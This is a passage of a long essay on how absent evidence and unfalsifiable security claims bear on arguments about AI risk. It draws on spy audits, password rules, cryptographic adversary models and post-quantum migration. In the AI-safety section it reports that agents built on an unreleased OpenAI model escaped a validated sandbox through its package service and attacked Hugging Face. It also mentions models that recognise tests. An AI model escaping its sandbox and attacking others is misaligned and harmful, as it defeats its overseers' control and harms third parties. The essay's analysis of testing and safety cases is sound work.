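Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay defended Warren. One suggested that officials may have had secret intelligence about a Japanese spy network. That could justify a higher starting probability, but the lack of sabotage should still have lowered it. Another pointed out that there might have been no saboteurs, disorganised saboteurs or a disciplined organisation, and that the lack of sabotage favoured a disciplined organisation over disorganised saboteurs. This is correct, and the ministry can put figures on it.

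Suppose that one spy in four is careful enough that the audit notices them only 5% of the time, and that it notices the other, careless spies 80% of the time. The 10% chance of a spy is then made up of a 2.5% chance of a careful one and a 7.5% chance of a careless one. After a quiet audit, the chance of a careless spy falls to 1.6%, while the chance of a careful one rises slightly to 2.6%. The rise occurs only because the audit has made a careless spy less likely. Relative to there being no spy, a careful spy is slightly less likely than before, and the chance of a spy of either kind has fallen to 4.2%.

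Adding "and it hides" to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable. Here, "there is a spy and he is careful" is a quarter as probable as "there is a spy". Someone who starts at 10%, sees a quiet audit, replies that the spy must be a careful one and reports 9.6% has ignored this reduction. The 9.6% would be justified only if he had believed before the audit that any spy would be that careful. In that case, an alarm would have raised the chance of a spy to only 36%, compared with 90% for an alarm from the stronger audit.

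How much an assumption about hiding lowers a claim's probability depends on the opponent. Almost every spy tries to hide, so adding that a suspected spy is trying to hide lowers it very little. But the assumption that he can defeat this particular audit is about his skill and needs its own support.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that insisting on falsifiability is reasonable only when we have no reason to think that powerful agents are steering the investigation away from the truth. Nature does not plant false clues, but Richard Nixon's White House obstructed the Watergate investigators, who might have given up too early if they had dropped any theory that met contrary evidence. Still, Keeley finds it curious that conspiracy theorists treat evidence against their theory as evidence for it, because they think it shows how badly the authorities want people to believe the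 official story.

In his view, a conspiracy theory becomes unwarranted when it requires too much distrust. As time passes without proof, the believer must suppose that more and more people and institutions are lying or deceived, until hardly anyone is left whose word could support any belief. The ministry's case is similar. Suppose that the police, an allied intelligence service and three other bodies also investigate and find nothing, and that a careful spy would have an even chance of deceiving each of them. The chance that he deceives all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if all five relied on the same forged records, he would have to succeed only once, and five clean reports would be little better evidence than one.

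Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulations*, is less forgiving and treats dismissing all contrary evidence as a central feature of conspiracy theories. The arithmetic suggests that each view fits a different case. A claim that includes concealment from the start, and is given a correspondingly lower probability, can reasonably be maintained after a search finds nothing. Napolitano's objection applies when a defender adds more concealment after each search and never lowers the probability.

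### Two ways to misread a clean audit

Suppose the ministry's audit finds no evidence of a spy, and two officials disagree about what this shows. Nora, who runs the budget, says it proves the ministry is safe. Felix, who runs security, says it proves how cunning the spy is, and raises his estimate of the probability that there is one from 10% to 30%.

Nora's conclusion would follow only if the audit never missed a spy. Even when the 80% audit finds nothing, there is still a 2.2% chance of a spy, which may be too high for a ministry that keeps military secrets. If Felix is right that spies are nearly always careful enough to escape detection, Nora has learned almost nothing. German officers reasoned much as she does when they trusted their Enigma cipher because they had no proof that anyone had broken it.

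Felix's error is larger. Suppose he thinks the audit would notice a spy 5% of the time. By his own figures, the chance of a clean result was then 98.6%. If a clean result justifies believing there is a 30% chance of a spy, he was almost certain beforehand that he would soon have good reason to believe 30%, so he should have believed nearly that already. Starting from 10%, the highest figure a clean audit could justify is 10% divided by 98.6%, or 10.1%, and then only if an alarm would have proved that there was no spy. Team B, a panel that reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976, reasoned similarly when it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines.

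Nora and Felix disagree because they have different estimates of how often the audit would detect a spy. If they gave the two estimates, 80% and 5%, equal weight, a clean result would leave them both thinking there was about a 6% chance of a spy. They could do better by asking a trusted official to play the spy and seeing whether the audit detects the official.

*CleanScore* (2026) describes a similar search in AI testing, an audit for whether a language model has an advantage on the published form of benchmark questions. In simulations with 200 questions from a set of mathematics problems, the researchers planted a ten-point advantage. One statistical rule flagged it 96% of the time. A stricter rule, which guards better against false claims, flagged it 5% of the time and raised false alarms in at most 0.4% of audits. For someone who began with a 10% belief that the model had such an advantage,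 a clean result under the stricter rule would leave about 9.6%, nearly the same as in the case of the careful spy. Nothing in the simulation was trying to hide the advantage. The clean result was nearly worthless because of the choice of rule, and a reader who saw only the words "no advantage found" could not have known that.

Planting a spy shows how often the audit catches spies of similar skill. A foreign service's best agent may be more skilled, so Nora should treat the measured rate as an upper estimate of the audit's chance of catching that agent. The same difficulty arises with AI models that recognise tests.

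### An opponent that does not exist yet

Suppose the ministry worries instead that a neighbouring country will found a brilliant spy service within five years, and puts the chance at 10%. Auditing its own staff now would not help it estimate that chance. The service has no spies to detect yet, so an audit will be clean 99% of the time whether or not the neighbour later founds it. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and fifty clean audits would leave the chance at 10%.

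The staff need evidence about whether the neighbour will found the service and what the service would be like. A better search might find a hidden spy, but it would not provide this evidence.

Finding no evidence can still help answer the first question, if people look in the right place. A spy service needs a training school and money. Suppose that a country planning one would show signs of it in its public budget 80% of the time, and that a country with no such plan would show similar signs 1% of the time. Finding no such signs would then reduce the chance that the neighbour is planning a spy service from 10% to 2.2%, the same reduction as in the first audit. This depends on the service needing a school that shows up in the budget. If the neighbour trained its agents in secret, the lack of signs could again be due to concealment. For the second question, the staff could study the neighbour's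 existing services, or work out what any spy service would have to do to get past the ministry's defences.

The same applies to superintelligent AI. No such system has taken over the world, but nobody has built one, so even people who think one eventually will take over expected none to have done so yet. The absence of a takeover is therefore not evidence for or against the circumvention claim. The behaviour of today's systems can be informative, but only to the extent that the claim makes some of that behaviour more likely than it would otherwise be. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) uses Bayesian reasoning to show that, under certain conditions, the lack of a good argument for a claim is itself a good argument against it. This is another kind of evidence that doesn't require the adversary to exist. For example, nobody has offered a good reason to think that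 leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, and somebody probably would have if it were. As with the audit, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely a good argument was to turn up if the claim were true. Kovarik and colleagues doubt whether existing methods could reveal an extinction risk, which is a reason to put that chance fairly low for AI.

A clean audit of a current model counts against the claim that the model is secretly dangerous, even if the person who made the claim replies that the real danger will come from its successors. That reply is a separate claim about systems that do not exist yet. It may be true, but it has its own prior probability and needs its own evidence.

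## Claims that a defence is enough and claims that it is needed

Some claims about defences are hard to test even when the attackers exist and strike every day. Thieves constantly try stolen and guessed passwords on online accounts, and companies can count many of the accounts that thieves take over. Yet for decades, most of the standard advice about passwords was given without evidence that people who followed it lost fewer accounts.

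Advice about defences mixes two kinds of claim. "This fence will keep the deer out" is a sufficiency claim, meaning that the defence is enough to prevent a bad outcome, and a single deer among the lettuces refutes it. "Without a fence, your lettuces are not safe" is a necessity claim, meaning that one is not safe without a certain defence. A neighbour with no fence and a full lettuce bed does not refute it, because the deer may come tomorrow.

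### Herley's proofs

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, set out this difference formally. He lets x stand for whatever protects something valuable, such as the password on a bank account, and Y for the set of every x that will avoid bad outcomes. He doesn't define a bad outcome, assuming only that people recognise one when it happens. If a thief guesses the password and empties the account, the password was not in Y. But no observation can show that a password is in Y, because that depends on everything that will ever happen to the account. He calls a set "untestable" when nobody can observe that something belongs to it, and proves three claims.

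Claim 1 is that a prediction with no time limit, such as that a bridge will collapse "one day", can be verified but not falsified. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but a thief could still guess it the next day.

Claim 2 is that no observation can falsify a necessity claim about an untestable set. Suppose someone says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. If X is the set of passwords that long and Y is the set of secure passwords, the claim is that all of Y lies inside X. To refute it, we would have to find a secure password with fewer than eight characters. Short passwords are easy to find, but we can never observe that one of them is secure.

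Claim 3 is that a sufficiency claim becomes unfalsifiable when someone turns it into a necessity claim. Suppose an expert says that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing. A thief who guessed one would prove the expert wrong. If the expert says instead that only such passwords are safe, Claim 2 applies and nothing can prove the claim wrong. The same observations seem to support both versions, so it is easy to move from "enough" to "needed".

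Mathematics can't make up for the lack of observations here, because any proof that a defence is necessary has to assume that attackers can do certain things. Proofs in cryptography must also assume that attackers cannot do something, and if that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will expose the error. But if designers wrongly assume that attackers can do something, such as steal the file of stored passwords, nothing that happens will reveal the mistake.

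These results concern strict refutation, but a claim that nobody can strictly refute may still be testable, like the two engineers' estimates for the bridge. Herley's fifteen quiet years would count heavily against an expert who had put the yearly chance of a successful guess at 20%, and in favour of one who had put it at 1%. But people who write password rules seldom estimate that chance.

### Redefining security

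If we call a system secure when it meets a list of goals, such as encrypting every file, anyone can check whether it is secure. But the owner wants to avoid harm, and the original problem returns when we ask whether meeting the list is enough for that, or whether every item is needed. An attacker who finds a way in that the list left out shows that meeting it was not enough, but nothing could show that an item was unnecessary, because we would have to observe that a system without it will stay safe. Owners usually respond to a successful attack by adding to the list, which suggests that their aim was always to avoid harm.

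Under a stricter definition, a system is secure only if harm *cannot* happen. Any system that meets this definition is in Y, because harm that cannot happen will not happen. But nobody can observe that harm is impossible, and we can't infer from the definition what other safe systems must have. For example, everyone in a concrete bunker may be safe from hail, but it doesn't follow that people need a bunker to be safe from it.

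A more modest approach is to say that a measure improves security, without calling it necessary. "Security is better if people change their passwords regularly" looks easy to test by comparing people who do with people who don't. If those who do lose fewer accounts, the evidence supports the claim, and if they lose more, it counts against it. The difficulty comes when the two groups do equally well. Herley gives three reasons why a defender of the measure might not accept this as a refutation:

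- The measure may be a second line of defence. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers may currently prefer an easier route, and turn to this one when somebody closes the other.
- The attack may be too rare to show up in the numbers.

Each of these is sometimes right. But if a defender can always use one of them, nobody can show that a useless measure is useless. Defining a password as "more secure" when it withstands more guesses doesn't help, because that makes the claim true by definition and leaves open whether anyone will attack by guessing.

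### How precautions pile up

A newly discovered attack, or even an imagined one, is a reason to add a precaution, but no observation can show that an existing precaution is unnecessary. Herley and van Oorschot observe that people can justify adding a new measure in many ways but can never justify dropping an old one. Useless measures therefore accumulate, unless people never accept any.

Martijn Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in security*, describes the same thing from his experience as head of information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Anyone who proposes removing a control must answer the objection that the system will be less secure without it, and no evidence can refute that objection. Recent European rules also make executives personally liable for serious security failings, which gives them another reason to keep every control. But keeping every control is also risky, because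 security software can fail. In 2024 a faulty update to one company's protective software crashed about 8.5 million computers.

Unfalsifiable advice is also hard to rank. We could compare two measures if we knew how much each reduced thefts, but when each rests on its own untested assumptions, we can only judge which assumptions seem more plausible. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most. Even one expert may be unsure. In June 2009 the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal that websites should stop hiding passwords behind dots as people type them, but a week later he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

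Advice that piles up in this way can become impossible to follow. Experts told people to choose a different strong random password for every account. Herley (2016), in the slides for a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, calculates how much someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise if each password had 40 bits, meaning it was drawn at random from about a trillion possibilities. The passwords take 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. Remembering which password belongs to which account takes about 525 more, the base-2 logarithm of the 100 × 99 × … × 1 ways to match them. The total is about 4,525 random bits, equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. A separate password for each account is enough to stop a breach at one company from exposing the others, but experts who treated it as necessary were demanding something that no ordinary person could do from memory.

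Waste of this kind matters most when it recurs. A bank that installs an encryption method it wrongly thinks it needs wastes most of the money at installation, whereas a pointless password rule inconveniences customers for as long as it lasts.

### How experts dropped two password rules

Experts did eventually debate two password measures thoroughly. In the late 1970s, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended requiring passwords to mix letters, digits and symbols, because users were choosing English words. People assumed that this rule would make users choose random-looking strings, and according to Herley and van Oorschot, hardly anyone checked for three decades. Checking was difficult partly because Morris and Thompson had also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what users had chosen.

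Better evidence came when researchers studied large collections of real passwords. Zhang and colleagues found in 2010 that when organisations forced people to change their passwords, many of the new ones were easy to guess from the old ones. That year, Weir and colleagues attacked large sets of leaked passwords and found that the usual formula for password strength poorly predicted how well a password resisted guessing.

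In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose earlier standard had helped to spread the character rule, said that organisations "should not" impose such rules or require regular password changes. In *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically*, jpluimers (2025) notes that the wording had changed to "shall not" by August 2024. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) keep both bans, but require services to force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Passwords must have at least 15 characters when they are the only protection and at least eight when there is a second check. Services must also reject common or leaked passwords and allow password managers, programs that store passwords so that users don't have to memorise them.

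NIST explains that databases of leaked passwords showed the character rules were less useful than people had thought, and that the rules make passwords much harder to remember. Someone who would have chosen "password" tends to choose "Password1" if the rule requires a capital and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know this and try those passwords early.

The researchers refuted a claim the rule depended on, that it would make people choose passwords that were hard to guess. They did not refute the claim that a password without a symbol is insecure, which, by Claim 2, nothing could refute. A necessity claim can lose its support this way if someone states how the precaution is supposed to work and it turns out not to work that way. This took nearly forty years for passwords. The new 15-character minimum would also be unfalsifiable if read as a claim that shorter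 passwords are never secure.

### Saying when a defence should make a difference

Herley's repair is to state the conditions under which a measure should visibly improve outcomes. If those conditions hold and people without the measure do as well as people with it, the speaker must accept that it doesn't help. The statement also needs a time limit, because of Claim 1. One such statement would be "Among people whose passwords thieves have stolen and tried, those without a second login check will lose more accounts within a month than those with one."

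Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, tested something very close to this. Multifactor authentication requires a further proof of identity after the password, such as a code on the user's phone. The researchers, all at Microsoft, which sells the product, studied business accounts from April to September 2022. They estimated that attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. The comparison is limited because the extra check was not assigned at random, and organisations that use it may be more careful in other ways.

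Their other test is more convincing. From 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they picked out 7,861 that had the extra check and on which attackers had demonstrably used the password. The check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Because the attackers already had the right password, most of them would have got in if the check had been useless, and the researchers would have seen it. Codes sent by text message failed more often (1.66% of the time) than notifications in a dedicated app (0.97%).

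Other advice has done less well. DeKoven, Randall and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security*, monitored about 15,000 computers for six months and mostly found no strong link between practices such as using antivirus software or installing updates and fewer clear signs of compromise. For the three reasons already given, this doesn't prove that the advice is useless, but it gives people who offer it some reason to say when it should help.

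The repair works for a layered defence if the outer layer sometimes fails. Microsoft's researchers could study the second check because thieves had already beaten the password. Where the outer layer has never failed, somebody has to switch it off to test the inner one. Such tests are usually run under mild conditions, but an attacker skilled enough to beat the outer layer may also be unusually good at beating the inner one. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away their details, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A success rate against ordinary thieves is therefore a poor basis for a worst-case claim.

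Defences against rare attacks are harder to test. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year, and a measure stops it completely. If researchers follow a million people with the measure and a million without it for a year, they should expect about one victim, which is almost no evidence. After five years they should expect about five, all in the unprotected group. If the measure did nothing, the chance of five victims all falling in that group would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the measure only halved the risk, researchers would need to follow about 47 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They can't make this kind of comparison for a one-shot risk such as human extinction.

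### Which claim is the AI claim?

People who argue about AI safety also make both kinds of claim, and often move from one to the other within a single argument.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| "This measure will hold." | One break | No observation |
| "Some adversary would break this measure." | No observation | One break |
| "Without this precaution we are not safe." | No observation | No observation, since a disaster would show only that one system without the precaution was unsafe |

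A developer who relies on a safety measure claims that the measure is enough, and events can suddenly refute that claim. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment that the company had tested and validated. They got out through the service that supplied software packages, the only part of the sandbox with any route to the internet, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that the claim that a sandbox has no way out covers every possible input, while each test it passes covers only one.

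They also prove that any program that looks for weaknesses and stops after a set amount of effort will report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe systems, however well it chooses what to try. Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program is safe for all inputs, but Kang and Kim note that such a proof protects the real system only if, among other things, the mathematical description matches what people run.

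The circumvention claim about a single measure is the negation of the developer's claim that the measure is sufficient. The July break confirmed the circumvention claim for that sandbox but did not show that every other sandbox would fail too.

The circumvention claim alone usually doesn't support the policies that people draw from it. "Companies must not build such a system until they have adopted this precaution" rests on a necessity claim, which doesn't follow from the failure of some other measure. If a burglar can pick your lock, that doesn't show that you need a guard dog. You may instead need a better lock or an alarm, or nothing at all if he has no interest in your house. To justify the dog, somebody has to argue that the burglar would come, that cheaper measures would fail and that the dog would work. The last is a sufficiency claim, so the person who recommends the dog can be refuted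 too.

The general version of the claim comes much closer to a policy. If no measure would hold against a sufficiently capable AI, and a break would be catastrophic, then we are safe only if nobody builds one. In Herley's terms, every safe future lies inside the set of futures without such an AI. To refute this directly, we would have to observe that a future with such an AI will stay safe, which Claim 2 rules out. The claim could still be true, but as with the password rules, evidence for or against it has to bear on the reasons behind it, such as Hinton's premise that smart AI systems will quickly come to seek more control. A more modest policy might not need a necessity claim. Its supporters could argue only that a precaution lowers the risk enough to be worth taking, though they would then need to give some estimate of the reduction.

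The phrase "sufficiently capable" is a separate obstacle to testing. Herley objects to advice that applies "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can ever show that an attacker met the condition. If the defence survives, someone defending the advice can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. A warning about a "sufficiently capable AI" has the same defect until somebody specifies what the AI can do, what tools it has and how much time it gets. "An AI that can do a professional hacker's job, given a week and one monitored internet connection, will escape from this sandbox at least once in 100 attempts" is a claim that 100 failed attempts would refute. A critic could then make a new claim about a more capable AI, but if such predictions keep failing, we should trust the reasoning behind them less.

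Developers also use elastic terms. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that an AI system is unable to cause unacceptable harm. A red team, playing the attacker, lists ways the system or its users could cause such harm and designs simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to complete. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on them. The argument also requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the system and its users at thinking of harmful plans. Unless the developer says how to check this, the phrase is as vague as "sufficiently capable".

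*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that developers make conditional claims instead of absolute guarantees, such as the claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant tests of misuse and consistency. Anyone who can run those tests could refute that claim, but a system can be as safe as its predecessor and still not be safe enough.

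## Worst-case assumptions in cryptography and security engineering

Cryptographers have always had to defend against people they know little about. A code that protects military plans may have to hold for decades, and its designers can't know who will attack it or what those attackers will have learned by then. So they specify what an attacker can do and require the code to resist everyone who fits that description, rather than promising that it will resist a "sufficiently skilled" attacker. People who make the circumvention claim often cite this practice as a precedent for assuming the worst about AI.

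### Writing down what the attacker can do

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a cipher that thousands of units use may take years.

An adversary model extends this idea. It is an explicit statement of what an attacker can see, do and compute, and of what counts as a successful attack. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, gives the standard one for digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to attach to a message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Cryptographers describe the attack as a game:

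1. A referee creates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses any message and the referee signs it. She studies the signature, chooses another message, and continues for as many rounds as her time allows.
3. She submits a message that the referee has not signed, with a signature of her own.
4. If the signature passes the public check, she wins.

Suppose a bank signs payments with a simplified form of RSA, a widely used scheme. The bank's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. To check a signature, anyone can cube it, divide by 33 and see whether the remainder equals the amount of the payment. To sign, the bank raises the amount to the power of its secret key, 7, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33.

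The attacker asks for signatures on payments of £2 and £7, and the bank returns 29 and 28. She multiplies these to get 812, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 20. She submits a payment of £14 with 20 as the signature. The cube of 20 is 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, so the signature passes and she wins. She never learns the secret key, and the same trick would work if the public key were hundreds of digits long. Designers of real systems prevent it by scrambling each message before signing it, so that multiplying two signatures no longer produces a useful third signature.

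This game makes the attacker's task easier than it would usually be in practice. Few banks would sign whatever a stranger asked them to, and she wins even if she forges a signature on a meaningless message. Cryptographers don't expect to meet such an attacker. They give her these advantages because a scheme that survives her will also survive weaker attackers, and because they can't foresee how other people will use the scheme. The assumption is a design requirement, like the rating of a fire door. A builder can install a door rated for an hour of fire without predicting that a fire will last that long.

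The requirement also has limits, which Naor states with three numbers. For keys of size n, no attacker who runs for at most time t may win with probability above ε. Suppose an attacker tries to guess a secret key of 128 random bits, at a trillion guesses a second, for a year. Her chance of success is about one in ten billion billion. That figure covers only guessing, but a full security statement covers every method that fits within the time limit, including methods nobody has thought of, so a single attacker who wins within that limit with probability above ε refutes it.

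### Assumptions that anyone can try to break

Cryptographers can rarely prove such a statement outright. They usually prove that a scheme is secure on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Naor points out that such a proof helps little if nobody could find out that the assumption is false. In his example, Alice shows Bob a new signature scheme and says it rests on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature after seeing many genuine ones. Bob wonders whether that differs at all from assuming that the scheme is secure.

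Naor proposes sorting assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. Ideally, the designer publishes a puzzle that people could solve if the assumption were false, and anyone can check a solution.

| Naor's class | What it takes to set a puzzle and check the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Little work, even if the attack rarely succeeds | Factoring large numbers is hard. |
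| Falsifiable | Work that may grow in proportion to how rarely the attack succeeds | Undoing RSA's scrambling without the secret key is hard. |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The checker may have to run the attacker's own program | This signature scheme is secure. |
| None of these | Nobody knows a way to check | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the secret number behind them. |

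The top two classes differ greatly in how much work testing takes. If an attack works once in a million tries, the work for an efficiently falsifiable assumption grows with the logarithm of a million, about 20 in base 2, while for a merely falsifiable one it may grow with the million itself.

If only a few numbers in a million are easy to factor, the assumption that factoring is hard may be false by the designer's own standard, yet a single randomly chosen puzzle would almost certainly be hard. Naor therefore lets the solver choose from a large random set of numbers, which probably contains an easy one.

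The exact assumption in the last row is that for every program that produces such pairs, there is a companion program that produces them along with the secret number. To refute it, someone would have to exhibit a program and show that it has no companion. The general circumvention claim in the dispute about AI, that for every safety measure there is a way around it, has the same form.

The best-known public challenge is to factor numbers from a list that the company RSA began publishing in 1991, with cash prizes until 2007. Anyone can check a solution by multiplying two numbers. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored an 829-bit number from the list. The calculation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, so they spread it over many machines.

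Their success did not refute the assumption that factoring is hard, because they used a known method that requires steeply more work as the number gets larger. By the usual estimates, the 2048-bit keys now in common use would take about four billion times as much work to break with the same method as 1024-bit keys. This estimate doesn't apply to new methods. Naor also warns that someone with more computing power than the designer expected can solve a challenge without contradicting the formal assumption.

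A new method can also refute an assumption by a margin too small to matter in practice. The 3SUM problem, for example, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A well-known assumption is that solving it for a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that no method can lower the exponent below 2. A method with an exponent of 1.999 would refute this assumption, which computer scientists have used to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either.

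For a list of a billion numbers, such a method would save only about 2% of the steps, before counting any overheads. It would barely affect anyone who had relied on 3SUM being slow in practice, but anyone who had used the assumption to prove that another problem has no faster solution would lose the proof. It helps to state limits in numbers because such a method would refute the claim that no method is faster, but not the claim that no method is fast enough to matter.

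An assumption also becomes more credible when it survives serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not merely from the absence of attacks. Similarly, finding nothing in the ministry's audit was evidence that there was no spy only if the search was likely to find one. Naor concedes that his classes ignore an assumption's history of attempted attacks, although a public challenge is a good way to create such a history.

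### An attacker nobody has built

Cryptographers also prepare for a machine that does not exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly and so break RSA. Such a computer would use the physics of very small things to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. As Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, people have spent billions trying to build one, but it "still isn't here". The US National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told the owners of classified networks in September 2022 which quantum-resistant methods they would have to adopt.

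Work on post-quantum cryptography began before any quantum computer could break current encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. According to the NSA advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. Replacing the encryption afterwards would not protect the copies, so for any particular secret this is a one-shot risk. In 2023 guidance, the NSA was especially concerned about information that must stay secret for a long time.

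The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until the attacker's machine exists. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the NSA's estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. If it takes 20 years, and the last message sent under the old system must stay secret for another ten, the total is 30. An agency then has a reason to start now unless it is confident that the machine is more than 30 years away, even if it doesn't believe the machine will arrive by any particular date.

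Nobody can test a quantum codebreaker before someone builds it, but its design is specific enough for engineers to estimate what it would need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million imperfect qubits, its basic units, would take about eight hours to break a 2048-bit RSA key. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Other researchers can check such estimates line by line and measure the error rates they depend on.

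Sceptics have replied in two ways. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that errors will always overwhelm a large quantum computer. One working machine would refute this prediction, and Google's demonstration in 2024 that a larger error-correcting code made fewer errors already counts against it. In a 2025 paper, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published quantum factoring records by matching them with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. They also pointed out that the experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor anyway.

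Their criticism of the factoring records is fair, but it is weak evidence about when a capable quantum computer will be built. A quantum computer needs a great many reliable qubits before it can factor any large number, so we should expect unimpressive records for years even if such a machine is on its way. Error rates and qubit counts are better evidence because they should improve earlier.

Governments have brought their deadlines forward. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new American national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. An executive order has also moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google has set itself a target of 2029.

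### The attacker who came instead

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warned that AI might break the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption, which protects web browsing and messages. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are nonetheless moving their own systems to quantum-resistant methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

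The discovery counted without anyone adding AI to the adversary model, because a statement about every attacker within a time limit already covers a mathematician, a spy agency and a language model. It changed how much confidence people had in the statement. The new weaknesses do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which rest on different mathematics. Organisations that had already switched to those standards because of a machine that still doesn't exist had therefore also protected themselves against a discovery they did not expect.

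They were partly lucky. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards. Goldwasser explains that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" and doesn't improve on known attacks by ordinary computers. But Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. According to Otto, the official advice gives as much weight to how easily an organisation can replace its cryptography as to how strong it is.

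Outsiders cannot yet judge the weaknesses that the two companies disclosed privately, because the companies, with good reason, are not publishing their methods. Tsai quotes a report that British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists. Naor's challenges suggest how a company could give the public more evidence without showing attackers how its method works. If the method could break a real key, its owner could solve a published puzzle and reveal only the answer. A method that is still too slow to use could not be demonstrated this way.

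### The security mindset

Schneier (2008) writes in *The Security Mindset* that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. As an example, he recalls opening a toy ant farm and finding a card to post to the company, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. One reader replied that good engineers think about failure too. Another answered that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike.

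In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist, the expert uses arithmetic to show why intention matters. Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A computer that fed it a billion random inputs every second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky adds that what matters is systematic selection for the rare input, whether or not the motive is hostile.

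He then divides the mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is the ability to imagine attacks and block them. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords may encrypt the file and hide the encryption key elsewhere on the computer. Hiding more keys in more places adds little protection, because someone who can read both the file and the first key can probably read the other keys too.

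The deeper skill is to notice what a defence assumes and remove that assumption. For example, a computer can scramble each password in a way that nobody can easily reverse, and store the result instead of the password itself. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares it with the stored result. The programmer then no longer has to assume that nobody will read the password file, though she may still protect it in case the scrambling has a flaw.

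Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He had proposed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. When someone told him this was unlikely, he replied, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Engineers could build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approved it, and then nobody would need to know the speed. This is the kind of design requirement a cryptographer would set, and it is persuasive partly because it adds little burden.

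Some of his claims are harder to check. He has his expert say that people without the security mindset always fail to secure any system that is at all complex, but also that nobody can fully put the mindset into words. If a complex system held up, a defender of the claim could decide that its designer must have had the mindset, just as the speaker in the earlier example decided who was a true Scotsman.

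### Separate reasons for assuming the worst

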